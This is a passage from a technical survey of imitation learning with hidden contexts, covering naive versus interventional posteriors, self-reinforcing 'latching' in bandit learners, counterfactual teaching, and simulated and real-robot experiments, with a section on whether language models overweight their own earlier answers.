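p_naive(*z* | *h*ₜ) ∝ p(*z*) P(*s*₀ | *z*) ∏ π_E(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *z*) P(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *z*),

where the product runs over the steps before *t*. If the learner produced the history, each action came from its own policy π(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ), which doesn't receive *z*. That factor is the same for every context, so it cancels when the posterior is rescaled to add up to 1:

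p_int(*z* | *h*ₜ) ∝ p(*z*) P(*s*₀ | *z*) ∏ P(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *z*).

This is the interventional belief. The learner's actions still appear in the transition factors, because a skid after braking is different evidence from a skid without braking, but the learner's choice of those actions no longer counts as evidence. If the expert drives first and then hands over, the learner should keep the policy factors for the expert's steps and drop them for its own.

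The name comes from causal inference, where do(*a*) means setting the action to *a* regardless of what normally determines it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the difference with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the prize box, while a learner without this knowledge opens a box at random. The naive posterior then gives probability 1 to the prize being in the opened box, because no expert would have opened the other one. The interventional belief stays at ½, which is correct because the learner finds a frog half the time.

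With either belief, the learner can act on an average of the expert's policies:

π(*a* | *h*ₜ) = Σ_z p(*z* | *h*ₜ) π_E(*a* | *s*ₜ, *z*).

Vuorio and colleagues point out that behavioural cloning with a memory, given unlimited demonstrations, learns exactly the policy that uses the naive posterior. More data or a larger network therefore can't correct the error. An inference network has the same problem if it trains only on demonstrations and then receives the learner's own history.

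The two posteriors agree if the observations quickly reveal the context. They differ most when the expert's choices reveal much about the context but the observations that follow reveal little.

### A bandit with five arms

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. In the version by Ortega and colleagues, one of five arms, chosen uniformly at random, is the right one. The expert knows which it is, pulls it with probability 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The right arm gives positive feedback with probability ¾, and each of the others does so with probability ¼.

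Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 and gets negative feedback. In the naive posterior, arm 3 has weight 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15 and each of the other four arms has weight 0.1 × ¾ = 0.075. The probability that arm 3 is right rises from 0.20 to 0.15/0.45 = 0.33, even though the feedback was negative. Without the policy factor, the weights are ¼ for arm 3 and ¾ for each other arm, and the probability falls to 0.25/3.25 = 0.08.

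The gap widens if the learner keeps pulling arm 3 and the feedback stays negative:

| Pulls of arm 3, all with negative feedback | Naive posterior for arm 3 | Interventional belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Each pull of arm 3 multiplies its naive odds against any other arm by 6, because the expert prefers the right arm six to one. Negative feedback divides the odds by only 3, so they still double. As the odds rise, the learner pulls arm 3 more often, which raises them further, a process called latching.

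Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of learner. One naive learner pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and got positive feedback only five times. Another pulled a wrong arm 14 times, and the third settled on the right one. The three interventional learners first tried several arms, and each pulled the right arm in at least eight of its last ten pulls. Six runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they illustrate the mechanism.

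The interventional learner's rule amounts to drawing a context at random from the current belief and acting as the expert would in that context. This is Thompson sampling, a bandit method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. It converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions. Vuorio and colleagues add that it may not be the fastest way to identify the context, because the learner never chooses an action for the information it would bring.

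Latching can even help when the hidden variable is only a preference, as in the obstacle problem. The transitions are the same for both preferences, so the interventional belief stays at ½, while the naive posterior makes the learner commit to the side it started on.

### When a latched learner stays latched

Let *p* be the probability that the expert pulls the right arm, *r* the probability that it pulls any given other arm, and *e* the probability that the feedback is wrong. Suppose the learner is almost certain that a particular wrong arm is right. It then acts as the expert would if that arm were right, pulling it with probability *p* and each other arm, including the one that is actually right, with probability *r*. The table shows how each pull changes the log-odds of the wrong arm against the right one, with L = ln((1 − *e*)/*e*).

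| Arm pulled | Probability | Change from the choice itself | Average change from the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong arm | *p* | +ln(*p*/*r*) | −(1 − 2*e*)L |
| The right arm | *r* | −ln(*p*/*r*) | −(1 − 2*e*)L |
| Any other arm | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The feedback column follows from the error rate *e*. When the learner pulls the wrong arm, negative feedback arrives with probability 1 − *e* and lowers the log-odds by L, while positive feedback arrives with probability *e* and raises them by L. The average change is *e*L − (1 − *e*)L = −(1 − 2*e*)L. Pulling the right arm gives the same average, with positive and negative feedback swapping roles.

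Weighting each row by its probability gives the average drift towards the wrong arm:

(*p* − *r*) ln(*p*/*r*) − (*p* + *r*)(1 − 2*e*) ln((1 − *e*)/*e*).

The learner can stay latched forever if this drift is positive. For the bandit above, the first term is 0.5 × ln 6 = 0.90 and the second is 0.7 × 0.5 × ln 3 = 0.38. The drift is about 0.51 nats per step (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), which multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong arm by 1.67 each step and by about 28,000 over 20 steps. A lucky pull of the right arm with positive feedback divides the odds by 18, so the learner can escape early on, but escape becomes less likely over time. The interventional belief has no first term, so its drift is −0.38 and the learner leaves the wrong arm.

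The condition can be made simpler. Divide both terms by *p* + *r* and write *u* = *r*/(*p* + *r*). The first becomes (1 − 2*u*) ln((1 − *u*)/*u*), and the second is the same function with *e* in place of *u*. This function falls steadily between 0 and ½, so for feedback that is right more often than wrong, the drift is positive exactly when

*e* > *r*/(*p* + *r*).

The right-hand side is the expert's error rate when only the correct arm and one wrong arm are considered. A latched learner therefore stays latched if the feedback is wrong more often than this. Under the same condition, negative feedback fails to lower the odds of the arm just pulled. In the bandit, the feedback is wrong 25% of the time, while the expert's two-arm error rate is 1/7, or about 14%.

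Vuorio and colleagues varied how random the expert and the environment were in this bandit and found the same pattern. The naive policy matched the expert only when the expert's choices were more random than the environment's responses.

If the feedback is pure noise, each of the naive learner's actions comes from exactly the same distribution as the expert's next action after the same history, so its whole sequence of actions looks like an expert's. It favours one arm and occasionally tries the others, but that arm is the right one only a fifth of the time. Comparing its actions with the demonstrations would not reveal the fault, because the two differ only in how the actions relate to the context, which neither record contains.

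### The phase transition

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a five-armed bandit over a grid of error rates for the expert and the feedback. They distinguish off-policy methods, such as behavioural cloning, which train only on the expert's histories, from on-policy methods, which also train on the learner's own. In the bandit, the off-policy learner used the naive posterior and the on-policy learner used the interventional belief. They ran each learner for 2,000 steps in 100 trials at every grid point, then checked whether it made mistakes noticeably more often than the expert.

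The on-policy learner matched the expert everywhere except where the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some regions and failed in others, with sharp borders between them. In one failing case, it picked an arm at random and was still repeating it after 2,000 steps, so it was right a fifth of the time.

The condition derived above predicts where such borders should lie. If the expert errs with probability ε and then picks one of the other four arms at random, *r* = ε/4 and the threshold is ε/(4 − 3ε). A learner that knows the feedback's error rate can learn as much from feedback that is wrong 90% of the time as from feedback that is wrong 10% of the time, so there is a matching threshold above one half.

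| Expert's error rate | Latching can last if the feedback is wrong between |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% and 97.3% of the time |
| 20% | 5.9% and 94.1% |
| 40% | 14.3% and 85.7% |
| 60% | 27.3% and 72.7% |

At 80% the expert picks arms at random, and the range disappears. This prediction agrees with what Swamy and colleagues observed: cloning tolerates noisier feedback when the expert makes more mistakes. They attribute this to a more random expert visiting more of the histories that the learner will produce. In terms of the posterior, a more random expert's actions are weaker evidence, so treating the learner's own actions as the expert's does less damage.

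The formula should reproduce the shape of their grid but not its exact borders, because they also made each learner replace its chosen arm with a different one at the expert's error rate. Suppose the expert errs 40% of the time and the latched learner samples its arm from its policy before this noise is added. The learner then pulls the wrong arm only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of the time, and the threshold rises from 14% to about 20%. They also scored each point in the grid as a pass or a failure, which may make the transition look more abrupt than it is. Just above the threshold the drift is weak, so many runs should still escape.

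Both learners in this test knew the expert's policy and the feedback probabilities. The test therefore isolates the effect of the policy factor in the posterior, but it does not measure how well either learner could estimate the policy or the probabilities from recordings.

### Conditions for matching the expert in the long run

Swamy and colleagues also ask when a learner that starts without the context can eventually do as well as the expert. Their criterion is that the average imitation gap, which is the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's, shrinks to zero as the episode grows longer. A learner can make early mistakes and still meet this criterion, provided that it can recover from them.

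Their guarantee needs three conditions. First, the history must eventually reveal what matters about the context, whichever policy produced that history. Second, some policy that uses the history must be able to match the expert more and more closely. Third, H, the most that the expert would lose in recovering from one arbitrary error, must not grow with the length of the episode.

Let ε(*t*) be the learner's error at step *t*, the largest difference from the expert that any test in a chosen class could detect. The long-run gap is then at most

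- H times the long-run value of ε(*t*), for methods such as DAgger that query the expert in the learner's own histories;
- the long-run value of ε(*t*), for methods such as GAIL that compare the learner's trajectories with the expert's;
- the sum of ε(*t*) over all steps, for behavioural cloning, where the error is measured in the expert's histories.

In the first two cases, errors that die out leave no gap. The bound for cloning adds up every error, including the unavoidable early ones, when the learner cannot know the context. The paper shows that the bandit meets the conditions if exploration noise keeps the learner pulling every arm. The share of positive feedback then identifies the right arm.

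A bound that doesn't shrink doesn't prove that cloning fails, so the paper adds an example in which it does. A learner walks along a cliff and falls at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). This error approaches zero, but so does the probability of still being on the cliff after T steps, which is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … = 1/(T + 1). The printed proof adds up the probabilities of falling and gets an infinite gap, which is impossible with bounded rewards, but its conclusion that the learner fails is right. However, the example has no hidden variable, and nobody can climb back up, so H grows with the length of the episode and the on-policy guarantee doesn't help there either. The bandit is better evidence for the difference between the two kinds of method, because cloning fails there even though mistakes are always recoverable.

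### Running at a hidden speed

Swamy and colleagues then ran experiments with two simulated robots. In the HalfCheetah task, a two-legged runner had to reach a target speed between 0 and 3, drawn at random for each episode. The expert received the target, while the learner received only a signal of whether its current speed was above or below the target. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot received its target, between 0 and 1.5, only at step 200. Using 25 demonstrations per task, they compared cloning and DAgger, each with and without the last five states and four actions as input, over four training runs.

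A memory made cloning worse on both tasks. It didn't cause a sharp decline with DAgger, and with enough time DAgger predicted the expert's actions better with a memory than without. When the Ant's target appeared at step 200, every method's error dropped, and DAgger's dropped the most.

The comparison between DAgger and cloning is uneven because DAgger had more data, although both trained for the same number of steps. On HalfCheetah, DAgger collected 20 more trajectories with expert answers in each of nine rounds, so it ended with 205 trajectories against 25 for cloning. This doesn't affect the finding that a memory hurt cloning, since both versions of cloning had the same data. But a network with access to previous actions may learn to repeat them even when nothing is hidden, because consecutive actions are usually similar. The results therefore fit the latching account but don't show how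 much of the loss comes from a wrong belief about the target speed. Five steps of memory are also too few to test the claim about very long histories.

Swamy and colleagues connect the effect to earlier reports on self-driving cars. In those reports, researchers added past observations to a cloned policy and found that it repeated its steering, braking or acceleration.

### Teaching with the expert's answers

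Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme, called counterfactual teaching, that produces the interventional policy without computing a belief. At the start of each episode, the program draws a context and reveals it to the expert but not to the learner. At each step, the learner assigns a probability to every action, samples one, and carries it out. The expert then states what it would have done after the same history, and the learner's loss is the negative log-probability it assigned to that action. The program discards the expert's action and continues the episode from the learner's.

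The learner's action probabilities at each step leading to *h*ₜ are the same in every context, so they don't affect the mix of contexts among the episodes that reach *h*ₜ. The share of these episodes with context *z* is therefore p_int(*z* | *h*ₜ). The expert's answers average over this mix, and the loss is lowest when the learner's action probabilities match the frequencies of those answers, which gives the interventional policy.

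The procedure closely resembles DAgger, but it queries the expert for a different reason. DAgger addresses the learner's drift into unfamiliar states, a problem that fades if the learner can predict the expert exactly. Ortega and colleagues argue that when there is a hidden variable, the learner needs the expert's answers no matter how good its network is or how many demonstrations it has.

They leave open what to do when only recordings are available. If the learner picks an action that differs from the recorded one, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, because that recording may come from a different context. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about the hidden variable.

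EM supplies such assumptions. It fits the policy and the transition model separately, so the learner can use both in the E-step and then drop the policy factor at deployment. This requires recordings that show what follows a wrong action. The bandit's expert pulls each wrong arm 10% of the time, so its recordings include feedback from those arms. The expert with the two boxes never opens the wrong one, so no recording shows the frog. A nearly faultless expert therefore causes the worst latching and leaves the least evidence for correcting it. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone are enough in the ideal case of infinitely many demonstrations that each visit every state and action infinitely often. Their practical method gets the missing evidence from the learner's own exploration.

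### Do language models latch?

A language model learns from text whose writers knew and intended things that the text doesn't state. Ortega and colleagues argue that in a conversation, the model should treat the user's words as observations and its own as interventions. Otherwise, it takes a guess it has just written as information from a knowledgeable writer. They imagine a fast-food assistant that gets the menu wrong, accepts the customer's correction, and repeats the original mistake when asked again. They expect treating the model's own words as observations to do little harm when the rest of the text is informative, and the most harm when that text is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

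The closest test comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and then asked for a final answer. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the others a placeholder replaced it. The model changed its mind 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was not. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers.

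Behaviourally, this is latching, but the explanation by Ortega and colleagues accounts for only part of it. A model that can't distinguish its own words from other people's should give the same weight to an answer from someone else. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model, the effect disappeared, with change rates of 33.2% when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was not. The model therefore gave more weight to its own answer, even though only the other model's answer was new evidence. Strong evidence could still overcome the effect. On a trivial question about which of two numbers was even, the model changed a planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time. It also overreacted to opposing advice, responding about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule would warrant.

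Bandits give a more direct comparison. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models histories of pulls with one action repeated up to 100 times. The pulls came from a random policy, so an action's frequency was no evidence of its quality. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but tended to settle on the best of the few actions it had tried. The paper links the preference for frequent actions to supervised training on text and reports that reinforcement learning increased exploration.

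Two experiments found that language models commit early to one option, but they don't establish why. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models delegated tasks to one of two peers over 50 rounds. In most of the 30 runs, they chose the same peer nearly every time, and often it was the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) used two arms with equal rewards. The models almost always began with the same arm, and early wins made them persist with it. Both patterns match the behavior of the naive bandit learner, but a learner that explores too little would also produce them. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the rewards the same and change only who made the earlier choices.

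The hidden variable can also be the writer's competence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), models kept a running sum over many turns, and the experimenters inserted errors into the record of each model's earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for models with over 200 billion parameters. We would expect this if the model takes past mistakes as a sign that the text comes from someone who makes mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning rewards these models for success instead of plausible continuations, and their reasoning starts afresh each turn without referring to earlier answers.

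*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports that enough training on the model's own interactions removes these delusions without an expert's help. The actions in such data come from a model that doesn't know the hidden variable, so a model trained to predict them no longer learns to treat them as evidence about it. The data must include the environment's responses. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on its own text alone would only confirm its mistakes.

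A model must recognise its own words before it can treat them as interventions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models trained to act as assistants were more certain of the next word when reading their own text than when reading another model's. The gap was nearly absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, and a base model, trained only to predict text, didn't show it. The assistants therefore have the information they need to separate actions from observations. Their greater certainty doesn't show that they use this information correctly, because a latched learner would also become more certain.

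## Simulated tasks with a fixed hidden context

The bandit learners in the last section knew the expert's policy and the feedback probabilities in advance. Vuorio and colleagues built a learner that must work out both. It receives demonstrations without the context and can practise in the environment, but it gets no reward and can't question the expert. The 2022 version of their paper tested this learner on the bandit, and the 2024 journal version added three simulated control tasks.

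### One round of training

The learner has no list of possible contexts, so it describes each one with a code *c*, a vector of 8 to 256 numbers depending on the task. An inference network q_φ(*c* | τ) reads a trajectory and outputs a distribution over codes. A dynamics model p_ψ(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *c*) predicts the next state, and a policy π_η(*a* | *s*, *c*) picks actions. Each round has four steps:

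1. The environment draws a context at random, and the learner explores it for an episode without seeing what it is.
2. The inference network and the dynamics model train on the exploration episodes.
3. The inference network reads each demonstration and gives it a code.
4. The policy trains by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations, with the codes as an extra input. It then collects the next exploration episodes.

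In the 2022 version, the second step maximises the following quantity, summed over the steps of the exploration episodes:

E_q[ log p_ψ(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *c*) ] − β KL( q_φ(*c* | *h*ₜ) ‖ p(*c*) ).

The first term rewards codes that help predict the next state. The history *h*ₜ ends before that state, so the network can't copy the state into the code. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the codes close to a fixed prior.

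The fourth step maximises

Σⱼ Σₜ log π_η(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *c*ⱼ), with *c*ⱼ drawn from q_φ(*c* | τⱼ),

where τⱼ is demonstration *j*. This is ordinary cloning, with one code for the whole demonstration.

### Why the learner must explore for itself

Suppose the learner explores the icy bend by braking on half of all mornings, chosen at random. A quarter of the mornings when it doesn't brake are icy, the same share as overall, compared with only 4% of the mornings when the human drivers don't brake. A network trained on the drivers' recordings would learn to treat not braking as a sign of a dry road, and would later apply that rule to the learner's own driving.

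The exploring policy generally doesn't receive the context, so its factors cancel from the posterior and the network learns the interventional belief. The policy can still respond to evidence, because its factors cancel as long as its actions depend only on the history. In the 2024 algorithm, for example, it acts on a code inferred from the episode so far.

Vuorio and colleagues then apply the same network to the demonstrations. They argue that this is valid because the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. But the network ignores the expert's choices, which are also evidence about the context. If a driver brakes at the bend and doesn't skid, the probability of ice given the transition alone is 0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.999) = 0.23. Including the driver's decision to brake would raise it to 0.57. The labels are therefore less accurate than those of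 an exact E-step when recordings are short or the transitions give little information about the context. After many bends, the record of skids is enough to determine whether there is ice, and the difference disappears.

### Acting on a running belief

At deployment, the learner uses Thompson sampling, as in the bandit, but draws codes instead of contexts. If the inference were exact, the belief *b*ₜ would follow Bayes' rule one transition at a time:

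*b*ₜ₊₁(*z*) ∝ *b*ₜ(*z*) P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *z*).

A learner that brakes and skids would raise its probability of ice from 0.25 to 0.97. If it braked without skidding, the probability would fall to 0.23, and the learner would start the next bend with that estimate.

The 2024 version builds this recursion into the training objective by using the belief from one step as the prior for the next. The KL term then penalises only the change in belief, whereas with a fixed prior it penalises a confident belief at every step, however much evidence the history contains.

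Like λ in the discussion of posterior collapse, the weight β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, so the best belief follows Bayes' rule when β = 1. Vuorio and colleagues used β = 1 in the control tasks but 0.001 in the bandit, which in theory counts each piece of feedback a thousand times. The trained bandit learner still behaved almost exactly as it would under Bayes' rule. This may be because a code of 256 numbers can represent an uncertain belief as a single point, so the spread of q_φ doesn't have to represent the uncertainty.

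Drawing codes from the belief can also cause errors that later evidence can't correct. Vuorio and colleagues describe a robot that acts on a wrong guess and pushes an object out of its reach. None of the expert's policies covers how to continue from there. The researchers suggest giving the learner several attempts with a reset between them.

### How far this is EM

Like EM, the procedure alternates between inferring the hidden variable in each demonstration and refitting the policy, but the two steps optimize different objectives on different data. The inference network is trained to predict the next state in the exploration episodes, while the policy is trained to predict the expert's actions in the demonstrations. Progress on one objective isn't guaranteed to help the other. EM's proof that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls requires both steps to raise the same function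 F on the same data, so it doesn't apply here.

The four-demonstration example shows how the likelihood can fall. Its transitions are the same in both contexts, so they don't show which context a recording came from, and the inference network can only return the prior for every recording. Suppose the policies start at EM's solution, close to 0.9 and 0.1, with a log-likelihood of −9.27. Averaged over many draws, each context's policy then trains equally on all four recordings. Both policies go to 0.5, and the log-likelihood drops to −13.86, the value for plain cloning. Vuorio and colleagues state explicitly that their results don't apply when the hidden variable affects only what the expert does, as it does here.

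The current policy also has a different role than in EM, where it enters the posterior directly, so a better policy gives better labels, which in turn improve the policy. In this procedure it affects the labels only through the exploration episodes it produces. In the 2022 bandit experiment a random policy did the exploring, so the cloned policy had no influence on the labels, and the learner could have finished training the inference network before cloning the expert. This separation wastes evidence, but it also prevents a poor early policy from making the labels worse, which is how EM gets stuck in poor local maxima. Training the dynamics model and the inference network together can still get stuck, because they also have to discover a hidden variable.

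An offline variant in the paper's appendix is much closer to EM. It trains an inference network, a dynamics model and a policy on the demonstrations alone, with a single objective:

E_q[ Σₜ log p_ψ(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *c*) + log π_η(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *c*) ] − β KL( q(*c* | τ) ‖ p(*c*) ).

With β = 1 this is the evidence lower bound from the derivation, including the policy and transition factors. The resulting inference network is correct for the expert's recordings but not for the learner's own actions, so the algorithm uses the dynamics model to simulate episodes in which a policy acts without knowing the code, and trains a second inference network on those. The learner uses the second network at deployment. Vuorio and colleagues warn that this variant makes learning harder, and their experiments use the version with real exploration.

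### What the theorems cover

The paper's theorems concern which data are enough to determine the interventional policy. They distinguish three cases.

The learner does not need to explore if the demonstrations meet the strictest condition, which is that each one is infinitely long and contains every state-action pair infinitely often. The learner can then count which states follow each pair to get the transition probabilities for that demonstration's context, and count the actions in each state to get the expert's policy. Repeating this over many demonstrations shows how common each context is. From these quantities, the learner can construct the interventional belief and the policy that acts on it.

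The bandit comes close to meeting this condition. In 100 pulls, the expert tries each wrong arm about ten times, which gives an estimate of the arm's rate of positive feedback with a standard error of about 0.14. That is usually accurate enough to distinguish the true rates of ¼ and ¾. The condition is unrealistic for driving, because the expert would have to take every icy bend at full speed many times and return to the road each time. The theorem also assumes that the states and actions can be listed, which excludes continuous positions and speeds. However, its condition is a sufficient one, and learners can sometimes succeed without meeting it. In the simpler setting that Vandermeulen and Scott studied, three actions per recording were enough to identify two contexts from many recordings.

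If the learner can explore, the demonstrations don't need to cover every state-action pair, but the exploration episodes must visit each pair repeatedly and contain the same mix of contexts as the demonstrations. A car that explores only in summer, for example, would never learn how ice affects driving. The expert's transitions must also be enough to identify the context once the dynamics are known. If the expert driver always avoids the icy road, the recordings contain no skids, so the inference network can't identify which ones come from icy mornings.

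When these conditions fail, the learner has to query the expert, as DAgger does. They fail, for example, when no exploring policy can keep returning to every state, or when the expert's actions depend on more than the current state and the context.

If the interventional belief converges to the true context during the learner's own episodes, the learner's action probabilities approach the expert's. This holds only if the dynamics alone determine how the expert acts. If some drivers are bold on ice and others cautious, the inference network gives both the same code, and the cloned policy averages their behavior.

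The paper says its practical algorithm "provably converges to the interventional policy". The proofs establish what exact inference would find with unlimited data, but not that gradient training of three neural networks will reach the same result, so this part of the claim rests on the experiments.

### The bandit with learned networks

The bandit experiment used episodes of 100 pulls and ten training runs for each method. The naive learner was a recurrent network that cloned the expert from its histories. Because the bandit's probabilities are known, Vuorio and colleagues could compare each trained network with the exact policy it should have learned.

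The naive network closely matched the policy that uses the naive posterior. It predicted the expert well in the expert's own episodes, but when it chose the arms itself, it did not approach the expert's performance within an episode. The new method closely matched the exact interventional policy in both settings and approached the expert, but it needed exploration data and more training.

The researchers drew fresh expert data for every update to rule out overfitting. Training used 5,000 updates on batches of 100 episodes, for a total of 500,000 expert episodes, or 50 million pulls, so the naive learner didn't fail for lack of data. The experiment doesn't show how the new method would perform with a few dozen demonstrations.

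The training loss is a poor guide to these results. The new method predicted the expert's actions better than naive cloning did, partly because it inferred its code from the whole episode, so even its prediction of the first pull used feedback from later pulls. At deployment, the learner has to act before that feedback arrives.

### Three control tasks

The control tasks are harder because the states are continuous and an early mistake changes what happens later. Vuorio and colleagues modified three standard simulations:

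| Task | Hidden context | Added randomness | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Whether the controls for the left and right engines are swapped | A random action replaces the chosen one 15% of the time | 500 |
| HalfCheetah | Target running speed | The signal "too fast" or "too slow" is random 20% of the time | 1,000 |
| Ant | Position of the goal | Noise on the readings of the goal's distance and direction | 200 |

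In LunarLander, an expert often fires the same engine several times in a row to correct the craft's tilt. A naive learner with memory copies this pattern. If it starts with the wrong button, it treats its own choice as evidence that the button is right and presses it again. In HalfCheetah, the expert moves smoothly towards the target speed, so a naive learner may keep speeding up or slowing down, whichever it is already doing.

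Each method had five or six training runs. The paper compares the new method with naive cloning, an oracle with access to the context, DAgger and GAIL, and reports the returns as learning curves. The new method matched DAgger in two of the three tasks by exploring without any expert answers. This is a demanding comparison, because DAgger gets answers from an expert who knows the context.

GAIL was hard to train. The researchers had to collect 64 episodes between updates instead of 16, and the discriminator worked only when it was given just the next state, not the previous state or the action. This fits their earlier objection that adversarial training is unstable, although they were tuning a competitor to their own method.

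Only LunarLander has a context that changes what the actions do. In the other two tasks, the context changes a reading the learner receives, and the physics of running stays the same. Both effects count as transitions in the formal model, but the tasks provide little evidence about whether the method could learn, for example, how a robot moves on an unfamiliar surface.

The result also depends on the added randomness. Swamy and colleagues had found that DAgger beat naive cloning on HalfCheetah with a reliable speed signal, but when Vuorio and colleagues ran that version, naive cloning did as well as DAgger. They suggest that the earlier gap came from ordinary drift, because the cloned policy had trained on few samples. This is plausible because DAgger had far more data than cloning in the earlier study. It also fits the bandit calculation, in which latching lasts only if the feedback is wrong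 more often than the expert. Vuorio and colleagues then made the signal unreliable so that the task would test for latching. The control tasks therefore show that the method helps where latching occurs, but not how often it occurs in unmodified tasks.

A similar concern applies to simulations with randomised physics. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) describes a grid world in which a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall. The agent's position soon reveals the wind, so a model with no memory can predict well. A benchmark that varies a hidden parameter tests whether a model infers context from the history only if the current state leaves that parameter uncertain.

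### Data and access that a real task may not offer

The control experiments used large amounts of expert data too. The learner collected 16 new expert episodes in each of 300 rounds, or 4,800 in total. On HalfCheetah that is 4.8 million expert steps, with a similar amount of exploration. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to reduce these numbers and that this limits the method's use on real problems.

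The simulator also let the learner explore any number of contexts and make mistakes safely. A real car would have to find icy roads and skid on them. Exploration data from a safer setting would help only if it contained the same contexts.

Finally, the simulated tasks kept each context fixed for a whole episode, which allowed one code per demonstration. Real conditions often change during an episode. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of road friction, a hidden quantity that changes slowly during a drive and that an expert driver keeps estimating from wheel slip. With a single code per drive, the policy would have to average over icy and dry stretches.

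### Changing contexts and real robots

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) lets the context change within an episode. In one simulation, an airline's pricing expert knows the seasonal demand, which shifts about every 30 steps. In others, robots follow a target speed that varies as they run. The learner has only 40 recordings of 500 steps and can't explore. The recorded actions also contain noise the expert didn't intend. The method removes this noise with instrumental variables, a technique from economics.

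The method earned more than the other learners in every task. In the pricing task, cloning did about as badly with a memory as without one, and both were close to a random policy. The method relies on older parts of the history that the current noise hasn't affected. When the noise lasted 20 steps, those parts contained little information about the current demand, and the method did hardly better than one that ignored the context. Its target policy also averages over contexts given the expert's own histories, so it still treats past actions as evidence. The method therefore removes the noise but doesn't protect against latching. The study doesn't compare it with the method of Vuorio and colleagues.

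Experiments with a real drone provide evidence for the inference half of the procedure. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026) flew a quadrotor through changing wind that it couldn't measure. A recurrent network inferred a code from recent flight, and a dynamics model used the code to correct a standard physics model. Training alternated between updating these two models on the drone's own flights and improving the policy. When a familiar wind returned, the drone recovered in about one second, compared with five for a method that refitted its dynamics model each time. Over repeated rounds in intermittent wind, the tracking error fell from about 41 cm to 9 cm. In simulation, the codes formed separate clusters for different winds, although the training data contained no wind labels. But the policy was trained with a known reward,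 so the drone didn't have to infer anything from an expert's demonstrations.

*Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro, 2026) describes the closest real-robot test of imitation. A robot arm handled objects that looked identical but had their weight in different places. The learner was told which object each demonstration involved, so it didn't have to infer this from the recordings. It learned one number per object that helped to predict how the object would move, and cloned a policy that took this number as input. At deployment, it adjusted the number whenever the object moved differently from the prediction. As with the interventional belief, only the object's response counted as evidence.

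In a task of placing a soft pouch inside a frame, the robot succeeded in 18 of 27 trials, compared with 11 for the same kind of policy without the number. Some failures occurred because the estimate changed too slowly, so the robot tried to insert a visibly tilted pouch, which the ordinary policy never did. In a box-pushing task, the two policies were almost level at first, with 33 and 32 successes in 66 trials. The researchers then retrained the dynamics model on both demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, without changing the policy, and successes rose to 43. The improvement suggests that the demonstrations alone were too narrow to support accurate inference, but the added attempts began from the same box positions as the test. The gain on each task is just under two standard errors, treating the trials as independent.

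In a simulated lifting task, the method succeeded in at least 92% of trials with weight positions from the demonstrations, but in about 30% with new ones. The ordinary policy succeeded in 86% and 22%, respectively. Extending that policy's memory from 0.2 to 1.5 seconds did not change its success rate for demonstrated positions but lowered it to 7% for new ones.

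## Simulated tasks with changing intents or missing actions

In the last section, the learner inferred one hidden value for each demonstration. But a person clearing a table changes goals several times, and a video doesn't record the person's muscle commands. In both cases, the learner has to infer a hidden value at every step.

Changing intents are easier to handle than ice in one respect, because the learner picks its own intent when it acts. It doesn't need to infer one from its own behaviour, so it can't latch. The difficulty is in training, when the learner has to work out which intent the expert had at each moment.

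### How IDIL alternates

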